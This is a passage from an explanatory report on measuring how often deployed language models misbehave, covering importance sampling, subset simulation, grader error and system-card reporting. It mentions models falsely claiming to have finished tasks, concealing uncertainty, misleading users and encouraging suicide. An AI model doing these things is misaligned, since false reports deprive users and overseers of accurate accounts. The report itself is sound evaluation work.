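The score is zero if the two models' bad replies have the same distribution. On one swearing task, a model that Xun and colleagues altered with a carefully selected system prompt scored about 25. This means that real bad replies were $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times rarer among the altered model's bad replies than they should be. Steering scored worse. Training a copy of the model on genuine examples gave the best match, with a score of about 3, or a factor of 22.

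But finding those genuine examples requires a great many replies from the real model, which importance sampling is supposed to avoid. Across the 21 tasks, this kind of training matched the methods that use less compute only after about a million model runs, when the median task had about 300 real examples to train on. Counting 300 cases already gives the failure rate to within about 11%, so a company that only wanted the rate could stop there. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested was both efficient and faithful to the real model's failures.

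These results are compatible with the efficiency gains in *Estimating Tail Risks* because the tasks differ. A model that usually refuses a harmful request may answer it if only the opening sentence of its response changes, and the rest of the response can then be much like the real model's own harmful answers. Swearing in reply to an ordinary question can take many more forms. Xun and colleagues also found that blending with the real model improved every method they tried it on, and that altered models with better scores gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates.

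Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that only a language model could judge, in replies of up to 2,048 tokens: false claims to have a human body and encouragement of suicide. Every method did worse on these longer, less clear-cut tasks than on the simple ones, although the behaviours were not especially rare, at 22 and 86 cases per 100,000 replies respectively. The invented service's rate of 60 per 100,000 lies between the two.

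### Searching for risky queries

The early work on language models applied importance sampling to queries instead of replies. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three tiny models that always output the most likely next token, so that only the query was random. They drew queries from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random English words, and estimated how often each model would output a particular token. The true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. To check the estimates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion queries from each distribution.

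In one study, importance-sampling methods searched for queries that made a rare token more likely, then weighted each query by its probability under the original distribution. These methods were more accurate than plain sampling, but they are likely to fail if the search can't find any query that triggers the behaviour.

Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate the probability without finding an example. In one method, they recorded the model's internal state on ordinary queries, split each state into two parts, and recombined parts from different queries. A thousand queries give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token even if none of the original thousand did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It also did better than plain sampling, but generally worse than importance sampling.

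Most of the methods so far need access to a model's internal workings or its word probabilities, which outside auditors often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called *subset simulation*, which needs only the model's replies. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It starts with 1,000 random queries, keeps the 100 with the most severe results, and generates 900 similar queries that are at least as severe as the mildest of those 100. It repeats this until enough queries reach the target severity. Each completed round multiplies the estimated probability by one-tenth.

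In one test, the target was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens from Qwen3 14B. In the first round, the longest tenth of the replies had at least 440 tokens. Among queries whose replies reached 440 tokens, the longest tenth of replies had at least 645. Among queries whose replies reached 645, 33.1% reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%, from 2,800 replies.

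The saving is larger for rarer events. Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 replies to estimate that 2.3 in 10,000 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, led to at least 6,000 tokens. A plain sample of that size would contain about one such case. The method agreed well with plain sampling in the four settings where they compared the two, but they haven't validated it for much rarer events.

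Subset simulation works well for length because length varies by degree. Eshra and colleagues tested only overlong and repetitive replies. If the grader returns only "harmful" or "harmless" and the first 1,000 queries are all harmless, there is no basis for choosing which 100 to keep. A company could use the grader's confidence as a scale, but the search would then find only failures whose milder forms the grader already scores as slightly suspicious.

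The queries were also artificial. Eshra and colleagues used a language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, and the choice of that model changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong replies to 54.5% of the queries built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.9% of those built from Qwen3 0.6B's. They write that the probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same queries, but are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

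### Kinds of query that nobody sampled

None of these methods can account for a kind of query that is missing from both the sample and the search. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 queries at the invented service comes from a new app that formats its messages in an unusual way, and that the model has a 90% chance of failing on each one. The service would receive 10,000 of them a month and produce about 9,000 bad replies, but a set of 1,000 queries would have only a 1% chance of containing one. Extending the straight line from the other queries would still give a forecast of about 21 queries a month with an elicitation probability above 0.5, when the true number is over 10,000.

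An ordinary sample of 200,000 turns would have an 83% chance of containing at least one of these failures. Sampling thousands of answers to each of 1,000 queries gives detailed information about those queries, but can't replace sampling many different queries.

Small changes in wording can create a new kind of query. *Estimating Tail Risks* had another language model write 25 harmless-looking variations of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to get around the models' safety training. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

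The same paper reports successful predictions of the worst-query risk on unseen queries. The 7,725 reworded requests were split at random, with 30% used to forecast the rest. If the split was by individual rewording, as the description suggests, almost every "unseen" query had another version of the same request in the evaluation set. The chance that none of a request's 25 versions landed there is about 1 in 7,500. The result is good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests, but not about unfamiliar requests.

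Importance sampling over replies doesn't help here, because it starts from a fixed query. Importance sampling over queries could help, but the weights require the probability of each query under the original distribution. Wu and Hilton could calculate this probability because they had designed the distribution, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a real user will send a particular message. Xun and colleagues suggest simulating users with a language model, which would provide such probabilities. The estimate would then be correct for the simulated users, and if the simulator never writes messages like those from the new app, those messages would have zero weight.

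Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability on live traffic, so that a company can update its forecast as new queries arrive. In the example, the company would have to measure about 69,000 queries to have a 50% chance of including one from the app. The service receives that many in about three minutes, but answering each one just 100 times would take 6.9 million replies.

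## Adding up the errors and stating the result

The invented service now has a flagged rate, a corrected rate, several error ranges and a fifth of its traffic that nobody can read. It has to combine these to publish one figure with a range that doesn't understate the uncertainty. Survey researchers began working on this problem in the 1940s, and their framework, *total survey error*, needs few changes for AI systems.

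Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* divides errors by source into measurement errors, which concern what researchers learn about each sampled unit, and representation errors, which concern how well the sampled units stand in for the rest. It also separates variance, which makes repeated surveys differ from one another, from bias, which pushes all of them in the same direction.

*TED-On* (2019) adapts the framework to records of what people do online. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts it to evaluations graded by language models. For claims about an AI system in use, the errors covered so far fit into it like this:

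| Source of error | Kind | Does grading more turns reduce it? | What does reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Representation | Yes | More conversations |
| Grader | Measurement | No | Gold labels, several graders |
| Coverage | Representation | No | Access to the excluded traffic |
| Test conditions | Measurement | No | More realistic tests, or data from real use |
| Change after measurement | Representation | No | Newer data, repeated measurement |

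### Errors that a larger sample leaves alone

Messing's formula for the variance of an average score has ten terms, but two of them are enough to show the problem. With $N$ turns and $M$ graders,

$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{\sigma_{\text{turn}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{grader}}^2}{M}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the number of turns. Suppose the flag rates that equally reasonable graders would give the invented service have a standard deviation of 15 per 100,000. The standard error from sampling, allowing for clustering, is about 8. With one grader, the total standard error is 17, and grading 100 times as many turns would only lower it to 15. Averaging the rates from three graders on the original turns would lower the total to 12.

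Messing found a similar pattern when three language models judged 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 44% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies made up another 17%. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

One test on Chatbot Arena data treated the average over three judges and five prompts as the correct value. The usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained that value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, and more often with 100. The test shows how far one setup's result can be from the average, but detecting a mistake that all the judges share requires gold labels.

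Removing a bias can also make an estimate worse. Bit by Bit warns against insisting on unbiased methods, because a slightly biased one with little variance may come closer to the truth. The invented service's uncorrected rate of 60 per 100,000 is too high by 10 and has a standard error of 5.5 if turns are independent, so its typical error is $\sqrt{10^2+5.5^2}$, or about 11. The Rogan-Gladen correction with 10,000 random gold labels has a standard error of 22, so the uncorrected rate would usually be closer to the true rate, although the company needs gold labels to measure the bias. Reviewing all 120 flags and some unflagged turns avoids most of this trade-off between bias and variance, so the example continues with that method.

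### From 600,000 flags to 500,000 cases

The full calculation for the invented service is:

| Step | Rate per 100,000 turns | Turns a month |
|---|---|---|
| Project the flags to all traffic | 60 | 600,000 |
| Set aside the 20% of traffic outside the frame | 60 | 480,000 |
| Remove false positives (20 per 100,000) | 40 | 320,000 |
| Add the cases the grader missed (recall of 80%) | 50 | 400,000 |
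| Add the unseen traffic, assuming the same rate | 50 | 500,000 |

The company has now corrected the errors whose direction it knows. The remaining errors could make the estimate too high or too low, and the company assigns each one a factor. A factor of 1.3 means the true value is very likely (about 95%) between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3. The factors below are illustrative, and another service would need its own.

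Sampling error contributes a factor of 1.3. With a design effect of 2, the interval for the flags was 45 to 75 per 100,000, which is a factor of 1.25 to 1.33 around 60. The 1.3 is slightly too low, because only 80 of the flags are real cases, and a count of 80 gives a factor of nearly 1.4.

The grader's error gets a factor of 1.4, assuming reviewers read 30,000 unflagged turns. If they found three missed cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 69 per 100,000. Reading only 10,000 turns would leave a range of 40 to 96 and require a factor of 1.9.

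Incomplete coverage could also make the total up to 1.4 times the estimate, or 700,000, if the rate in the unseen traffic is within a factor of 3 of the rate in the frame.

We allow a factor of 2 for change after measurement when the claim is about the same model a few months later. We supposed earlier that the service's rate typically differs by 30% between weeks a few months apart. If 30% is the median difference and the logarithms of the differences follow a normal distribution, 95% of the differences are within a factor of about 2.1. (Raising the median factor to the power 2.9 gives the 95% factor.) A factor of 2 would be too small for a new model. In the data from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2's rate was within a factor of 2 of GPT-5.4's in only 13 of 20 categories.

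Test conditions don't need a factor because the company sampled real traffic. If the estimate came from replayed conversations, they would.

### Two ways to combine the factors

The true total is the estimate multiplied by one unknown error from each source, so the logarithms of the errors add up. If the errors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add up too, and the combined factor $F$ follows from the square root of the summed squares (adding "in quadrature"):

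$$\ln F=\sqrt{(\ln1.3)^2+(\ln1.4)^2+(\ln1.4)^2+(\ln2)^2}\approx0.88,$$

so $F$ is about 2.4. If all the errors point the same way and are all at their limits, the factors simply multiply, which gives 5.1.

| Errors included | Factor | Range for the monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 1.3 | 385,000 to 650,000 |
| All four, independent | 2.4 | 207,000 to 1.2 million |
| All four, in the same direction | 5.1 | 98,000 to 2.5 million |

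Adding the errors in quadrature is defensible if they have unrelated causes and all the factors describe the same level of confidence. Mixing a median factor with 95% factors would make the range too narrow. The method also treats each error as equally likely to raise or lower the total, which isn't quite true here because the unseen traffic can raise the total further than it can lower it. Using smaller downward factors for the grader and coverage would raise the lower limit to about 230,000, a small change compared with the width of the range.

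Multiplying the factors is safer when the errors may share a cause or when someone needs a limit that holds however the errors are related. But if the four errors were independent, the range from 98,000 to 2.5 million would contain the true value about 99.97% of the time, which is far more caution than most decisions need.

Cases in between need the correlations $\rho_{ij}$ between the errors:

$$(\ln F)^2=\sum_i(\ln F_i)^2+2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\ln F_i\ln F_j.$$

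For example, a model update could make bad replies both more common and harder for the grader to recognise. A correlation of 0.5 between the grader's error and later change would raise the combined factor from 2.4 to 2.7, and the same correlation between every pair of errors would raise it to 3.7.

Neither range is strictly a confidence interval. The method for calculating a 95% confidence interval gives a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples, but repeating the sample wouldn't change the coverage error. The factors for coverage and later change are judgements about what is plausible, and readers should be able to replace them with their own.

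An interval based on sampling error alone would still be more misleading, though it looks more rigorous. If the company graded 20 million turns and found the same flag rate, the interval for the projected number of flags would be about 585,000 to 615,000, which excludes the company's own best estimate of 500,000 real cases. The preface to *Total Survey Error in Practice* likewise warns that surveys' margins of error are too small when they omit major sources of error.

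### Where more money would help

The squared logarithms also show which error matters most. Later change makes up 62% of their sum, the grader and coverage 15% each, and sampling 9%. Here is what various improvements would do to the combined factor, if the errors are independent:

| Improvement | Combined factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 207,000 to 1.21 million |
| Grade four times as many conversations | 2.34 | 214,000 to 1.17 million |
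| Remove all sampling error | 2.32 | 216,000 to 1.16 million |
| Remove all grader error, or all coverage error | 2.26 | 222,000 to 1.13 million |
| Measure often enough to cut the factor for change to 1.4 | 1.90 | 264,000 to 947,000 |
| Limit the claim to the month measured | 1.72 | 290,000 to 861,000 |

The last option is free, because a company that reports only what happened in March doesn't need to allow for changes by June. For such a claim, the best use of extra money is gold labels or access to the unseen traffic. Removing either the labeling error or the error from unseen traffic would lower the factor from 1.72 to 1.53, while removing sampling error would lower it only to 1.61.

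A larger sample is the right choice when the behaviour is very rare. If the grader had found two cases instead of 120, the upper limit from sampling alone would be 3.6 times the estimate. Sampling would then account for about 70% of the sum, and more gold labels on the existing turns could not make up for having so few cases.

Groves and Lyberg say in *Total survey error* (2010) that most surveys never estimate every component of their error, because doing so is a heavy burden. The total survey error framework still helps researchers balance costs against errors when they design a study. An AI company can likewise start with a rough guess for each component of its error and spend its first month's budget on the largest one.

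Dobi and colleagues combine sampling error and uncertainty about the grader into one interval, using either an approximate variance formula or repeated resampling of the data. That suits Pinterest's daily figures, which describe content views on past days for which the company has logs. A chat company that has conversations it can't read, or one that makes forecasts, also needs to include the other factors.

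### What to publish

The invented service could state its result like this:

> In March, our model produced about 500,000 turns that broke this rule, or 50 per 100,000. The true total is probably between 290,000 and 860,000. We sampled 40,000 five-turn conversations at random from 80% of our traffic. We can't read the other 20% because of privacy settings, and we assumed the same rate there. If that rate were three times as high, the total would be 700,000. Version 3 of our grader flagged 120 of the 200,000 sampled turns. Reviewers confirmed 80 of the flags and found three missed cases in 30,000 unflagged turns. If we keep the same model, grader and sampling method, we expect the grader to flag between 27 and 132 turns per 100,000 in June.

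The counts let readers calculate their own intervals, and the sentence about the unseen 20% lets them try another assumption. The forecast for June allows for change between the two months and for sampling error in each. It omits the grader and coverage errors. These would affect both measurements alike, so a correct forecast wouldn't rule them out.

A forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether it failed. OpenAI uses one in the GPT-5.6 system card to compare simulated rates with real ones. If graders flag $k_1$ turns in the simulation and $k_2$ in real traffic, chance alone should keep the ratio of the two rates within a factor of

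$$\exp\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{k}}\right),\qquad \frac1k=\frac1{k_1}+\frac1{k_2},$$

about 90% of the time, if the true rates are equal. With ten flags on each side, that factor is 2.1, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 2 could just be unlucky. With 1,000 flags on each side, it is 1.08. The formula assumes independent turns, and clustering would make chance differences larger.

### Two system cards compared with the list

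The GPT-5.6 card is one of the most informative published examples, because it gives forecast rates for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Measured against the statement above, it has these strengths and gaps:

| Item | GPT-5.6 forecasts for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Population and exclusions | Users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, without multimodal conversations. The share left out isn't given |
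| Unit | Turns, per 100,000 |
| Dates | Past traffic from GPT-5.5, without dates |
| Selection | Uniform |
| Grader | Automatic, with a warning about precision but no measured error rates |
| Counts | The text gives neither the number of flags nor the sample size |
| Unseen traffic | No stated assumption |
| Forecast | A predicted rate for each category, which OpenAI can check after release |

OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, but the uncertainty in that rate depends on the missing counts. If the rate came from 200,000 turns, it represents about 17 flags, and the exact 95% interval is 5 to 14 per 100,000. If it came from a million turns, the interval is 7 to 11. OpenAI is careful to say that these turns "would be graded as violating" its policy, which is a claim about the grader's output. But it applies the rate to all "production conversation turns", although the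 sample left out some users and all multimodal conversations.

OpenAI publishes the size of its simulation error, which few outsiders could estimate. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as misleading users. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance. Under the normal-curve assumption used above, the two medians correspond to 95% factors of about 1.7 and 3.2. If the invented service had based its estimate on replays with errors of that size, its combined factor of 2.4 would rise to 2.8 with the smaller error or 4.4 with the larger.

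That uncertainty is large compared with some of the changes OpenAI predicts for GPT-5.6 Sol, such as a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and a roughly 30% fall in false claims to have finished a task. Comparing two simulations cancels the errors they share, but the card's median errors don't show how much of the error cancels. OpenAI also discounts a predicted rise in fabricated facts, partly because the grader for that category has lower precision. If OpenAI published that precision, readers could judge how much of the rise to discount.

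Williams and colleagues report more of the full list in their study of GPT-5.4, including dates and approximate sample sizes. They don't give the graders' recall or false-positive rates, so readers can't estimate the true number of bad replies.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published the number of simulated coding tasks and the number of severe flags for each model. These counts made it possible to calculate the interval around the claimed halving in an earlier section. The card also has a dated change log, where OpenAI noted, for example, that it had corrected some health-test scores after finding a misconfiguration. Deployment rates need such a log too, especially for changes of grader.

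### Laws and standards

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a related requirement that online platforms report the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues worked out their sample sizes because the Act leaves "accuracy" open to interpretation. Dobi and colleagues write that platforms are increasingly expected, under regimes like the Act, to measure how often users see violating content. Both the requirement and the expectation concern content moderation, and a company could meet them without estimating how often its own chatbot misbehaves.

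In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. According to Messing, it separates a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. This is the distinction between a sample and its target population, applied to test questions instead of real use.

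*Chinks in the armor*, an article in a Statistics Canada journal, describes a system that Biemer and colleagues developed for Statistics Sweden to score the quality of its statistics. The system divides accuracy into sampling error and seven other types of error, including frame error, nonresponse and measurement error. The agency uses the scores to evaluate and improve its products. An auditor could score an AI company's published rates in the same way, with a separate score for each source of error, so that readers could see if the grader was untested even when the sample was very large.
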